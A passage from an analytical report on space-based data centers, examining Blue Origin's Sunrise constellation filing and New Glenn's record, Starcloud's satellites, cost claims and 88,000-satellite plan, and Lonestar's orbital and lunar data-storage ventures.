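Blue Origin also did not disclose the satellites' mass or power, or a launch schedule. It wrote that the design was "currently being matured" and asked the FCC to accept the application without a finished plan for limiting debris. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) listed Sunrise in April, which began the review but did not approve the constellation.

Under FCC rules, a company has to launch half its satellites within six years of approval and the rest within nine. It also has to post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million, which it can lose if it misses the deadlines. Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive both requirements. It argued that the deadlines exist to stop companies from hoarding radio frequencies, and that it was not asking for priority over anyone else's use of them.

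That argument is reasonable for frequencies. But Behind the Black's *Blue Origin files FCC application*, a post on a space news blog, called the request "chutzpah" because Amazon, which Bezos also founded, was behind on its satellite deadlines. Amazon is a separate company, so its delays are weak evidence about Blue Origin. New Glenn's history is better evidence, since Blue Origin once planned to fly it in 2020 and first flew it in 2025. A $5 million bond would hardly matter to a company that has spent billions on rockets, so Blue Origin probably just didn't want to commit to a date for satellites it had not finished designing.

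### New Glenn's capacity and record

Blue Origin says New Glenn can lift 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit. A Falcon 9 that lands its booster can lift about 17. New Glenn's first stage has seven BE-4 engines, which burn liquefied natural gas, and it lands on a ship in the Atlantic so that Blue Origin can reuse it. The company discards the upper stage on every flight, as SpaceX does with Falcon 9.

Google, Starcloud, Lonestar and K2 Space all have to buy launches. A few other American companies make large rockets or are developing reusable ones, but none matches New Glenn's combination of size and reusability. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan is a heavy rocket but discards its booster, and Rocket Lab designed its reusable Neutron to lift only 13 tonnes. Blue Origin got this far largely because Bezos has funded it since 2000, through many years when it had little revenue. A startup would struggle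 to find investors willing to wait that long. Blue Origin has spent more than $3 billion on its Florida facilities alone, according to 王.

In the Sunrise application, Blue Origin put New Glenn's capacity at 70 tonnes instead of 45. The higher figure is for a larger version that has not flown, with nine engines on the booster and four on the upper stage. Blue Origin also wrote that it had already reused New Glenn. At the time, the rocket had flown twice and the first booster had been lost. Blue Origin first reused the rocket a month later.

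| Flight | Booster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | New, lost during descent | Reached orbit with a test payload |
| 13 November 2025 | New, landed on the ship | Launched two NASA probes to Mars |
| 19 April 2026 | Reused from the second flight, landed again | Left a mobile phone satellite in an orbit too low to use |

New Glenn has a good landing record. Blue Origin landed its second booster and flew it again five months later, while SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster on the rocket's 20th flight and took another 15 months to reuse one. New Glenn's upper stage has done less well. It failed on the third flight, and a customer lost a satellite.

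New Glenn's main weakness is how rarely it flies. Blue Origin is licensed for up to 12 launches a year from its Florida pad, according to the FAA's *Blue Origin New Glenn*, but has never made more than two in a year. Twelve flights carrying 45 tonnes each would put 540 tonnes in orbit. That is about a quarter of what SpaceX launched in 2025, and about as much as all other companies and countries launched combined.

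### The explosion on the pad

On 28 May 2026, Blue Origin was preparing New Glenn for its fourth flight, which was to carry 48 internet satellites for Amazon. Engineers loaded both stages with propellant for a hot-fire test, in which the engines run briefly while the rocket stays bolted to the pad. As the seven engines ignited, a fire broke out at the base of the booster, and moments later the rocket exploded. The satellites were not on board, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026).

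The explosion destroyed the rocket and the machine that carries it to the pad and raises it upright. It also knocked down a lightning tower and damaged the main support tower. The propellant tanks, which take a long time to replace, survived. The hangar also survived, along with another booster and three upper stages inside.

Blue Origin was still investigating the cause in November, and on the 10th it posted an update and promised more. The cause matters for the launch rate as well as for safety. A fault in the BE-4 design could affect every New Glenn booster and Vulcan, which uses the same engine. A faulty part or a mistake in the test procedure would probably be easier to fix.

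The damage stopped all New Glenn flights because Blue Origin had no other pad. Instead of replacing the destroyed transporter, the company moved directly to a method it had already been developing, in which workers do part of the assembly with the rocket upright. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026) showed the redesigned pad. According to Bower's *Blue Origin doubling launch pads at LC 36 following New Glenn Explosion* (2026), Blue Origin was also doubling the size of the launch complex during the repairs.

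Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, promised in June to fly again before the end of the year. By late October the company had rebuilt the tower and was aiming for November, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower* (2026). Bezos told Fox News that month that he expected a launch in December. On 4 November, Limp told employees that the flight had slipped to January 2027. He blamed delays in rebuilding the pad, caused partly by summer storms, according to 凤凰网's *蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), which cited CNBC.

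By the end of November, the earliest date for New Glenn's return to flight was 22 January 2027, according to *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* (Galluccio, 2026). The rocket has therefore not flown since the explosion. If it launches on that date, its third and fourth flights will be about nine months apart.

That would still be a quick recovery. After a Falcon 9 exploded on its Florida pad in September 2016, SpaceX took about 15 months to bring the pad back into use, while Blue Origin would take just under eight. But SpaceX resumed flights after four and a half months because it could use a pad in California. Blue Origin had planned a second Florida pad and one in California before its own explosion, and it needs them so that one accident doesn't stop its whole program again.

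### More pads and a very large customer

On 16 October 2026, Blue Origin announced that it would add two more launch and landing pads for New Glenn in Florida. It aims to support several flights a week by the end of the decade, according to Slashdot's *Blue Origin Announces $330M Upgrades to Rocket Facilities* (2026), which quoted CNBC. The company also expects to finish a $330 million expansion of Rocket Park, its manufacturing campus at Cape Canaveral, in summer 2027. In November it introduced Northstar, a new booster engine that it says is lighter and more powerful.

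Blue Origin can probably afford these plans. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was raising $10 billion from outside investors at a valuation of $140 billion. But building launch pads doesn't guarantee frequent launches. SpaceX took about ten years to go from three Falcon 9 launches a year to about 100, while Blue Origin wants to go from one launch in 2026 to more than 100 a year in about four years.

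Sunrise would also need a satellite factory on a scale Blue Origin has never operated. Launching 51,600 satellites within the FCC's usual nine years would mean building an average of 5,733 a year, or about 16 a day. As of January, according to Altagrove, Blue Origin had not yet said whether it would build its TeraWave satellites at Amazon's factory or at a site of its own. In March it was advertising jobs for satellite engineers and for a director of sales to data center customers, according to GeekWire.

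Amazon could take up much of New Glenn's capacity. On 3 December 2026 it ordered 120 more launches, starting in 2029, with room for 5,000 satellites for its Leo internet network, according to *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* (Neenan, 2026). Seventy of the flights will use a more powerful version of the rocket, according to *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin lands massive Amazon deal for 120 rocket launches* (The News International, 2026). Amazon already had 24 firm launches on New Glenn, and Blue Origin's current license allows 12 a year, so the combined 144 would take 12 years even if New Glenn carried nothing else.

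Blue Origin also has to launch TeraWave, Google's satellites and its lunar lander for NASA. SpaceX faces a similar conflict between its own satellites and other work, but it can keep using Falcon 9 while it develops Starship, whereas Blue Origin has only New Glenn. Giving priority to customers who pay now will delay Sunrise, but launching Sunrise first may drive away the customers whose orders would help Blue Origin increase its launch rate.

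The Amazon order could still help Sunrise in the long run. SpaceX made Falcon 9 flights routine by launching thousands of Starlink satellites, and Leo gives Blue Origin a similar reason to build many rockets and fly them often. Amazon also badly needs the launches. It is behind schedule because it couldn't secure enough of them, and in November it lost 40 satellites when a United Launch Alliance rocket failed.

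### How long 51,600 satellites would take

After Blue Origin applied for Sunrise, SpaceX sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's objection to SpaceX's proposed million-satellite constellation and asked the agency to apply the same arguments to Blue Origin. GeekWire reported that Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, called this "one of the funniest responses to an FCC filing of all time". Amazon had argued that SpaceX would need centuries to launch its constellation. At Blue Origin's permitted launch rate, Sunrise would take about 60 to 200 years to launch.

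The formula is:

years = 51,600 ÷ (satellites per launch × launches per year)

Blue Origin has not disclosed the weight of its satellites, so the table uses three assumptions about the number per launch. In the first, each satellite weighs 2 tonnes, the same as van Berkel's estimate for the Starlink V3, and flies on the current New Glenn. The second uses the average from Amazon's order, 5,000 satellites on 120 flights. In the third, each satellite weighs 1 tonne and flies on the planned version of New Glenn, which would carry 70 tonnes.

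| Assumption | Satellites per launch | Launches needed | Years at 12 launches a year | Launches a year to finish in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-tonne satellites, current rocket | 22 | 2,346 | 195 | 261 |
| Amazon's average | 42 | 1,229 | 102 | 137 |
| 1-tonne satellites, larger rocket | 70 | 738 | 61 | 82 |

These figures are optimistic because New Glenn will carry less than 45 or 70 tonnes to orbits as high as 1,800 km, and because bulky solar panels and radiators could fill the nose before the satellites reach the rocket's weight limit. They also depend on every flight carrying only Sunrise satellites.

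Blue Origin would also have to replace satellites as they wore out. If they lasted five years, 12 launches a year could sustain at most 1,320 to 4,200 satellites, or 3 to 8% of the planned number. Keeping all 51,600 in service would take 10,320 new satellites a year, which would require 147 to 469 launches. Blue Origin would have to build a new upper stage for each launch unless it learned to recover them.

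The company's only published launch-rate goal is several flights a week. Three a week, or 156 a year, would be just enough to sustain the full constellation with 1-tonne satellites on the larger rocket. At Amazon's average of 42 satellites per launch, three flights a week would sustain about 33,000. Two flights a week would sustain 36,400 with the larger rocket and the lighter satellites, and fewer in the other cases. The full constellation is therefore conceivable if Blue Origin meets its goal and flies almost nothing else. Amazon's order alone makes that unlikely before the mid-2030s.

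Even a partial success could make Blue Origin SpaceX's strongest American competitor. If it flew the larger New Glenn twice a week and gave half the flights to Sunrise, it would launch 3,640 tonnes of data center satellites a year, well over SpaceX's total for all payloads in 2025. After five years, it would have 18,200 tonnes in orbit, supplying 0.9 to 1.8 gigawatts at 50 to 100 kW per tonne. SpaceX would have 5 to 10 gigawatts after five years of 200 Starship flights a year.

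## Starcloud: from one Nvidia chip to a planned 88,000 satellites

Starcloud buys launches from SpaceX and processors from Nvidia, while Blue Origin has its own rocket and Google has its own chips. Starcloud's main advantage is that it started early. Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded the company in 2024 as Lumen Orbit and renamed it in 2025. Their earlier employers included McKinsey, Airbus and SpaceX's Starlink business, according to GeekWire.

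Johnston, the chief executive, got the idea after a weekend visit to SpaceX's Starship site in Texas convinced him that launch was about to change dramatically. He and Feilden first considered collecting solar power in space and beaming it to Earth, but they would have lost most of the energy on the way. They decided to put the computers in space instead, Johnston said in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* (2026).

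The company built its first satellite in 21 months with $3 million. Starcloud (2026) announced that it had raised $170 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The venture capital firm Benchmark and EQT, a private equity group that owns more than 70 data centers, led the round. Dina (2026) reports in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the company raised another $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion. Manhattan West led that round, and Nvidia and Cisco's investment arm joined as new backers.

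Starcloud has now raised $450 million in total. The stock market listing of SpaceX, its biggest competitor, helped by reviving investors' interest in space companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026). But SpaceX spent about 17 times that total on its AI business in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

### One chip in orbit

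Starcloud-1 launched on 2 November 2025 on a Falcon 9 rideshare. It weighed 60 kg and was about the size of a small refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Its main cargo was an Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centers on the ground. Starcloud says the H100 is about 100 times as powerful as any graphics processor (GPU) previously flown in space.

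By 10 December, Starcloud had run one language model on the satellite and trained another. The model it ran was Gemma, according to *Starcloud Achieves First Orbital AI Model Training with Nvidia H100 GPU*, a post on a summary site. Starcloud calls it "a version of Gemini", Google's flagship model, but Gemma is a family of much smaller open models. The model it trained was nanoGPT, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote largely for teaching. Starcloud trained it on Shakespeare's works until it could answer in a Shakespearean style.

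When the company listed the satellite's firsts in March, it did not say how long the training took. It may have been very short, since on the ground the smallest version of nanoGPT learns to imitate Shakespeare in about three minutes on an A100, the H100's predecessor.

CNBC's *Nvidia-backed Starcloud trains first AI model in space* described the Gemma run as the first time a large language model had run on a high-powered Nvidia GPU in space. ADA Space had already run Qwen3 in orbit on other hardware, so the Gemma run was a first only for that type of GPU.

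Starcloud's figures for its first satellite's power are inconsistent. Johnston has called it a one-kilowatt satellite, but the company also said that its second satellite, which it rates at 8 kW, would generate 100 times as much power as the first, which implies about 80 watts. Both figures could be right if small solar panels charged a battery that ran the computer in bursts. In that case, the computer could run at full power less than a tenth of the time.

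SatNOGS's volunteer-run satellite database listed Starcloud-1 as in orbit and operational in May 2026. Johnston says the satellite has sent back an enormous amount of data on how the chips behave.

The flight is good evidence that an ordinary H100 can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit, but it is almost no evidence about how reliable H100s are there. If half of all H100s failed within six months in space, a single one would still have an even chance of lasting that long. Starcloud-1 also didn't have to get rid of much heat, and Johnston told McKinsey that calling the satellite a data center "is a stretch". The data center that Starcloud originally proposed would draw 5 gigawatts, enough for about 4 million H100s and their servers.

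### The 5-gigawatt design

The founders published that proposal in September 2024, before they had flown anything. *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024) describes a single structure in a dawn-dusk orbit. Containers full of servers would dock to a central spine, all within a few hundred meters of one another, so that cables could connect the chips for training large models. The Beijing institute announced a similar approach a year later.

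The concept paper describes a 5 GW structure with solar panels measuring about 4 km by 4 km. The founders assumed silicon cells that convert 22% of sunlight and cover 90% of the array. On those assumptions, 16 square kilometers would generate about 4.3 GW, so the array would have to be slightly larger, 4.3 km on a side, to reach 5 GW.

For the radiators, they assumed white panels at an average of 20 °C that emit heat from both faces, with one face in the sun. They subtracted the heat that each square meter absorbs from the Sun and from Earth:

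770 − 123 − 14 = 633 watts

At 633 watts per square meter, shedding 5 GW requires 7.9 square kilometers of radiators, about half the area of the solar panels. But the 14 watts per square meter assumed to be absorbed from Earth is too low. The founders assumed that white paint would reflect Earth's infrared glow as well as it reflects sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Both faces of the panel would also be exposed to Earth. With these corrections, each square meter absorbs about 116 watts from Earth and sheds only about 530. The radiators would have to be roughly a fifth larger, which makes the design harder but not impossible.

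### The ten-year cost comparison

The founders' most striking claim was about money. They compared the cost of running a 40-megawatt data center for ten years in orbit and on the ground:

| Item | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million | $2 million (solar array) |
| Launch | None | $5 million |
| Power for chillers | $7 million | Not priced |
| Backup power | $20 million | None |
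| Radiation shielding | None | $1.2 million |
| Total | $167 million | $8.2 million |

Orbit looks 20 times cheaper here because Feilden and colleagues left out everything they expected to cost about the same in both places, including the chips. A 40 MW site could hold about 32,000 H100s, which would cost nearly $1 billion at $30,000 each. The $159 million saving is about a sixth of that. The saving would disappear if chips wore out faster in orbit, where nobody can replace them. If 9% of capacity were lost each year, as Forethought guesses, an average of about 20% of the chips, which would have cost about $190 million, would be out of service over five years.

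The founders also assumed an extremely low launch price. They expected future rockets to carry 100 tonnes for $5 million, which they said was about $30 per kilogram, but it works out to $50. Even that is just over a quarter of the $185 per kilogram that SpaceX hopes Starship launches will eventually cost it, before any profit.

They priced the solar array at 3 cents per watt, the price of ordinary mass-produced silicon cells. But to keep the array light, they proposed cells less than 25 micrometers thick, which provide more than 1,000 watts per kilogram. The estimate therefore combines the price of ordinary cells with the weight of thinner ones.

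The founders' cost estimate includes nothing for the radiators, which they expected to be by far the largest ever deployed in space, or for assembling the structure in orbit. They assumed that the satellite's body would cost about as much as a building on the ground.

Finally, they spread the costs over ten years and expected the structure to last about 15, with new containers replacing old ones. Starcloud has since told the FCC in its *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* that its satellites will last five years, so it would have to launch everything twice to match ten years of service on the ground.

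### Cooling and weight

Weight is the biggest problem with the comparison. The founders assumed that one 100-tonne launch could carry 40 MW of computing with its solar panels and radiators. Elsewhere in the same paper, they allowed roughly two launches, one for the computers and one for the panels and radiators, but even two launches would not be enough.

The solar cells would weigh 40 tonnes at 1,000 watts per kilogram, and the shielding would add another 40 tonnes at the founders' figure of 1 kg per kilowatt. The founders planned to fit about 300 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers into each container. At about 1.36 tonnes per rack, these would weigh about 400 tonnes. Starcloud could remove a lot of metal from a rack built for Earth's gravity, but it would have to remove more than three-quarters of the weight just to fit the racks on the rocket, without any shielding.

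Outside analysts have doubted the whole approach more than the physics of cooling. Forethought considered much lighter radiators feasible, though unproven at this scale. SemiAnalysis argued that radiators, solar arrays and launch would all have to become much cheaper. It also questioned how a server in orbit would recover from faults that normally need a technician.

Johnston plans to cool the satellites with a new folding radiator, which Starcloud was testing in spring 2026. He said in SpaceNews' *Starcloud's path to 88,000 computing satellites* that it weighs about a tenth as much per watt as the International Space Station's radiators and costs about a hundredth as much. The station's radiators shed 13 watts per kilogram, so Starcloud's should shed about 130. Even at that rate, the radiators for 40 MW would weigh about 310 tonnes and by themselves fill three of the launches in the founders'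 plan.

On repairs, he told McKinsey that large data centers on the ground often don't fix individual parts either. Their software routes work around a failed component, and Starcloud would do the same. This is a reasonable way to keep the service running, but Starcloud would still have paid full price for the failed chips.

Starcloud has also tested its chips in particle accelerators, three times with protons at a facility in Knoxville and once with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The heavy-ion test goes beyond Google's published tests, which used only protons, but Johnston gave no failure rates.

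Starcloud has dropped much of its original plan, at least for now. The founders titled their paper *Why we should train AI in space*, but less than two years later Johnston told SpaceNews that the company would not train models in orbit "anytime soon", because this would require docking together a large structure. He also expected training to make up less than 1% of AI work within five years. The first few generations of satellites will have no robotic maintenance and will burn up in the atmosphere after about five years.

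### The satellites it plans to launch next

| Satellite | Power | Launch date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | About 1 kW | November 2025 | In orbit |
| Starcloud-2 (two satellites) | 8 kW each | 2027 | Booked on rideshare flights |
| Starcloud-3 | 200 kW | 2028 to 2030 | Production lines under construction |
| Starcloud-4 | 5 GW | None given | Concept |

Starcloud-2 is already late. Starcloud promised in its original pitch, *Data Centers in Space*, to launch a larger satellite every year until it reached gigawatt scale. At the end of March 2026, the company still said Starcloud-2 would launch that year, although its website already gave 2027, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*.

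The satellite is supposed to carry several GPUs, including an Nvidia Blackwell, along with an Amazon Web Services server and a bitcoin-mining computer, according to The American Bazaar. Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centers, plans to offer its cloud service on the satellite, according to AI Magazine (2026). Starcloud's new radiator will make its first flight on the same satellite.

At 8 kW, each Starcloud-2 would be more powerful than either Google's prototype or China's Chenguang-1. The two Starcloud-2 satellites could together run about a dozen H100s, enough for Starcloud's first market, processing data for other spacecraft. Johnston said these customers would pay 100 or even 1,000 times the normal hourly price of a GPU, and that contracts already signed would cover Starcloud-2's cost. The customers include US defense agencies. He acknowledged that this market is much smaller than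 the one for serving people on the ground.

Boyle (2026) reports in *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* that Starcloud will also send a prototype to orbit the Moon in 2028 on a vehicle built by Firefly Aerospace. A computer there could help only spacecraft near the Moon, so the project has little to do with replacing data centers on Earth.

Starcloud-3 would be the company's first satellite meant to compete with data centers on Earth. It would weigh about 3 tonnes and supply 200 kW, or 67 watts per kilogram. That is more than the 50 estimated for SpaceX's Starlink V3 but less than Musk's figure of 100. The target is difficult because, if the radiator sheds 130 watts per kilogram, it will weigh about 1.5 tonnes, leaving about 1.5 tonnes for the solar panels, chips, shielding, structure and thrusters.

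Starcloud-4 is the original 5 GW structure under a new name. *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the area of its solar array as 2.5 square miles, but that figure is almost certainly the length of one side in miles, since 4 km is 2.5 miles.

### A very large contract at a very low price

Besides taking a place on Starcloud-2, Crusoe has agreed to buy 10 gigawatts of power from Starcloud for five years from 2032, Johnston told GeekWire. The price would be 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $13.1 billion. Crusoe or its customers would choose the chips, and Starcloud would provide the power, cooling and data links.

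The total sounds impressive until one divides it by the number of satellites. Ten gigawatts would take 50,000 Starcloud-3 satellites. Each would earn

200 kW × 43,800 hours × $0.03 = $262,800

over five years, which is also its whole working life. Johnston has said that orbital computing becomes competitive at a launch price of about $500 per kilogram. At that price, launching one satellite would cost $1.5 million, nearly six times what it would earn. Launch would have to cost less than $88 per kilogram just to break even, with nothing left to pay for the satellite. SpaceX's own target for Starship is about $185.

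Crusoe may pay separately for cooling and housing its chips, or the companies may have agreed on other terms that make the contract viable. Otherwise Starcloud would lose more money with every satellite it launched. Either way, the contract is for 50,000 satellites that nobody has built and that are due six years from now, so it is better evidence of Crusoe's interest than of future revenue.

Johnston's argument for $500 per kilogram depends less on cheap energy than the founders' paper did. He now expects the infrastructure around the chips to cost less than $5 million per megawatt in space, compared with $12 million to $15 million in the US, because a satellite needs no chillers, cooling towers or backup power. That would save $7 million to $10 million per megawatt. A Starcloud-3 satellite weighs 15 kg per kilowatt, so at $500 per kilogram, launch would cost $7.5 million per megawatt, using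 up most or all of the saving. Starcloud would also have to replace its satellites every five years, whereas a building and its power equipment can last for decades.

### The 88,000-satellite constellation

On 4 February 2026, two days after SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, Starcloud asked the FCC for permission to launch up to 88,000 satellites. The agency accepted the application for review in March. The satellites would fly in dawn-dusk orbits between 600 and 850 km, in shells up to 50 km thick. They would all have the same size and mass but could carry different computers. At 200 kW each, all 88,000 would supply 17.6 gigawatts, which the company rounds up to 20.

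The satellites would normally communicate with the ground only through laser links to networks such as Starlink, Amazon's Leo and Blue Origin's TeraWave. Johnston expects the satellites to handle any inference that can tolerate a delay of more than 50 milliseconds, such as writing code or answering customer service calls.

Starcloud did not give the satellites' mass in its application, but its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)* lists an average area of 0.221 square meters per kilogram. For a 3-tonne satellite, this comes to 663 square meters, averaged over different viewing directions. A flat satellite would measure about twice that face-on, or 1,330 square meters. Under the assumptions in the founders' paper, a 200 kW satellite would need about 740 square meters of solar panels and, after correcting the error about Earth's heat, 380 square meters of radiators. The total is 1,120 square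 meters, so the filing is roughly consistent with the satellite Johnston has described.

That is about five tennis courts per satellite. The founders had written that their design was unlikely to affect astronomy because it would be visible only at dawn and dusk, when the sky is too bright for most observations. But in April 2026 the American Astronomical Society (AAS) told the FCC that 88,000 satellites in these orbits would present a challenge "qualitatively and quantitatively different from any system currently in operation". The society also complained that the application was too vague to assess thoroughly, and that the effects could be much worse than it had described.

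The full constellation would weigh 264,000 tonnes, about 120 times what SpaceX launched in 2025. Launching it would take 2,640 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each, plus about 530 more every year to replace worn-out satellites. At $500 per kilogram, the initial launches would cost $132 billion. The $450 million Starcloud has raised would be enough to launch 300 satellites at that price.

### Buying launches from a competitor

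Starcloud designed its 200 kW satellite for Starship's deployment system, and Johnston has said that the constellation is "very dependent" on Starship flying frequently. In spring 2026 he expected SpaceX to start deploying V3 Starlinks around the end of the year and to start flying commercial customers' payloads 18 to 24 months later. He concluded that Starcloud's first Starship launch would be in 2029 or 2030.

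SpaceX was slightly ahead of that schedule. It put the first V3 satellites in orbit on 28 September, although it cut the flight short after an engine problem (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). If Johnston's guess of 18 to 24 months is right, counted from the September flight, SpaceX would start accepting outside satellites between March and September 2028, but it has plenty of its own to launch first.

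Starcloud may also lose its current way to orbit before Starship is available. SpaceX no longer takes bookings for Falcon 9 launches after 2028, according to *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026). *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) reported that executives at a conference in Paris in September said privately that it was already effectively impossible to buy a Falcon 9 launch for a commercial mission. Starcloud has its two rideshare places in 2027. It set aside part of the money it raised in August for later launches but hadn't secured any as of that month.

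Other rockets are not much help for now. A New Glenn could lift up to 15 Starcloud-3 satellites by weight, but it is still grounded and has a long queue of customers. Starcloud would probably also have to redesign the satellites to fit the rocket.

If SpaceX charged outsiders $1,500 per kilogram for Starship, Starcloud would pay $4.5 million to launch each satellite, while SpaceX would pay about $555,000 if it met its own cost target. According to Deutscher, SpaceX plans to start mass-producing AI1, a satellite with about as much computing capacity as Starcloud-3, as soon as the end of 2027. Starcloud also named SpaceX's Starlink network as one of its options for carrying data, and a SpaceX tracking service as one of its options for avoiding collisions.

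Johnston argues that Starcloud only has to be cheaper than data centers on the ground, and doesn't claim it can beat SpaceX on cost. He also argues that the large cloud companies will want a partner in orbit that lets them choose their own chips and keep their own customers. This is plausible because SpaceX now owns an AI developer that competes with several of those companies, so they may not want to depend on SpaceX. But his argument works only if SpaceX charges Starcloud a low enough price. Johnston's $500 is about 2.7 times what SpaceX hopes to spend, but SpaceX doesn't have to charge so little.

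Google is both one of those cloud companies and a potential competitor. Starcloud also hopes its radiator patents will protect it. They might stop another startup from copying its design, but SpaceX already has its own radiators.

Starcloud's relationship with Nvidia is not exclusive either. The two companies are working on a space version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computer, called the Space-1 module, according to Starcloud's August announcement. But on 1 December 2026, Nvidia unveiled a redesign of Vera Rubin for space that it had developed with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

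## Lonestar and Axiom Space: storage and small processors off Earth

Starcloud needs cheap launch because it wants to sell power and cooling by the gigawatt. Lonestar, the Florida company that stores data off Earth, and Axiom Space, a Houston company building a commercial space station, sell services that use very little of either. A solid-state drive draws perhaps 15 watts, or about 131 kilowatt-hours a year. On the ground, that electricity would cost about $13 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so free sunlight would save a Lonestar customer about a dollar a month per drive. Customers would need another reason to store their data off Earth.

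### Two landers that fell over

Lonestar's first lunar test, in February 2024, was software only. Lightwave's *Lonestar Data Holdings set to launch first moon-based data center* (2025) called it a "virtual data center". The software flew on Odysseus, an Intuitive Machines lander launched on a Falcon 9 on 15 February. Lonestar sent sample files to the lander in flight and got them back, according to Space Florida's *Florida Leads Successful Test Flight Sending Data to the Moon for Storage* (2024). Odysseus broke a leg on landing and tipped over, but Lonestar (2024) reported a full storage test from the surface. The customer was the State of Florida.

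The second payload, Freedom, had its own hardware. It carried an 8-terabyte drive, a capacity also sold for desktop computers, and one Microchip FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Tom's Hardware's *Phison and Lonestar launched cornerstone of lunar data center into space* describes the payload as the size of a hardcover book and acknowledges that "data center" might be a stretch.

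Freedom launched on 26 February 2025 aboard Athena, Intuitive Machines' second lander. On the way to the Moon, Lonestar uploaded, downloaded, encrypted and decrypted files, and processed data for customers including Valkyrie AI. Power, temperature and memory readings stayed stable, according to Lonestar's *Lunar Data Center Achieves First Success En Route To The Moon* (2025). This is the company's own account, but it would not be surprising for a drive and a small chip to work for a week in space.

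NASA reported that Athena landed on 6 March and also ended up on its side, in a crater about 250 meters from its target. Its solar panels could not recharge the batteries, and the mission ended after about 13 hours instead of the planned 10 days, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2 Mission Ends Less Than A Day After Lunar Landing*. Lonestar sent data to the lander and received status readings before the power failed. Chris Stott, then its chief executive, told the trade publication DCD, "We hit every milestone for our data center operations". The company also said, more modestly, that it had carried out most of its tests.

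Lonestar lost most of its time on the surface because of the landing, but even a perfect landing would have shown only that the drive could last ten days, and a backup has to last for years. Most of the Moon also goes dark for two weeks at a time, so a solar-powered vault would need batteries to keep its electronics warm until sunrise.

### Six lunar satellites, and a payload in low orbit first

A satellite does not have to land on the Moon and spends little time in darkness. In November 2024, Lonestar chose Sidus Space, a small Florida satellite maker, to build six storage satellites that would orbit the Moon, DCD reported. The companies later signed a $120 million agreement, which DCD described as preliminary. Lonestar planned to launch the satellites between 2027 and 2030. It has also discussed using L1, a point about 58,000 km from the Moon on the side facing Earth. A satellite near L1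 needs little fuel to stay there and is in sunlight nearly all the time, and the Moon never comes between it and Earth.

The six satellites appear to be no closer to a firm order. Sidus's work for Lonestar since 2025 has been for low Earth orbit. In October 2025 the companies agreed to put a storage payload on Sidus's LizzieSat-5 satellite, at 500 to 550 km, according to Sidus Space. By April 2026 they had moved it to LizzieSat-4, which Sidus Space (2026) expected to launch no earlier than the fall. It is not clear whether LizzieSat-4 has flown. Lonestar calls the service StarVault and has ordered a second payload, according to Via Satellite's *Lonestar Expands Launch Plans for Orbital Data Storage Payload* (2026). The second payload's target launch date is 2027, according to Lonestar's *Existing Agreement with Sidus Space Amended, Supporting Growing Demand* (2026).

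Lonestar's payload is one of several on the satellite, so the company doesn't need its own spacecraft. Under this arrangement, Sidus Space prices data storage and transmission separately, as a recurring service. The satellite also has a small Nvidia processor, the Jetson AGX Orin, which can pick out the data worth sending to Earth. The processor draws at most about 60 watts, which 0.15 square meters of solar panel could supply in constant sunlight.

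StarVault also offers key escrow, which means keeping spare copies of customers' encryption keys in case they lose the originals. Keys may be the most sensible thing to store in space, because they take little room and losing one can make a whole archive unreadable. A typical key is 32 bytes, so a million of them fit in 32 megabytes.

There is little evidence of demand. When Lonestar announced the second payload, its new chief executive, Steve Eisele, said that demand had "exceeded expectations", but the company named no buyers. In the same announcement, Lonestar counted four "data centers" already flown, two of them to the Moon. That total must include the software on Odysseus.

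Lonestar gained a named buyer on 4 December 2026, when Space Florida, the state's aerospace finance and development authority, selected it to store data in orbit. DeVine (2026) reports in *Why Florida is sending critical government records into outer space?* that Lonestar calls Florida the first government in the world to buy such a service. But Space Florida exists partly to help Florida's space companies, and it had worked with Lonestar since the 2024 test. An order from a bank, or from a government with no space industry to promote, would be better evidence of demand.

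Lonestar still describes the Moon as its long-term goal. According to w.media's *Lonestar signs agreement with NASA for space-based compute and data storage* (2026), the company signed an agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center in May 2026 to study lunar data storage, starting with technical assessments. The agreement does not include an order for satellites.

### Why keep a backup 384,000 km away?

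The delay is the least of the problems. A radio or laser signal takes

384,000 km ÷ 299,792 km/s = 1.28 seconds

to reach the Moon, so a request and its answer take about 2.6 seconds. That would be maddening for someone editing a document, but it hardly matters to someone restoring a lost archive. It does matter how the software asks for the files. Fetching a million files one at a time, and waiting for each before requesting the next, would add 30 days of delay. Fetching them as one archive would add 2.6 seconds.

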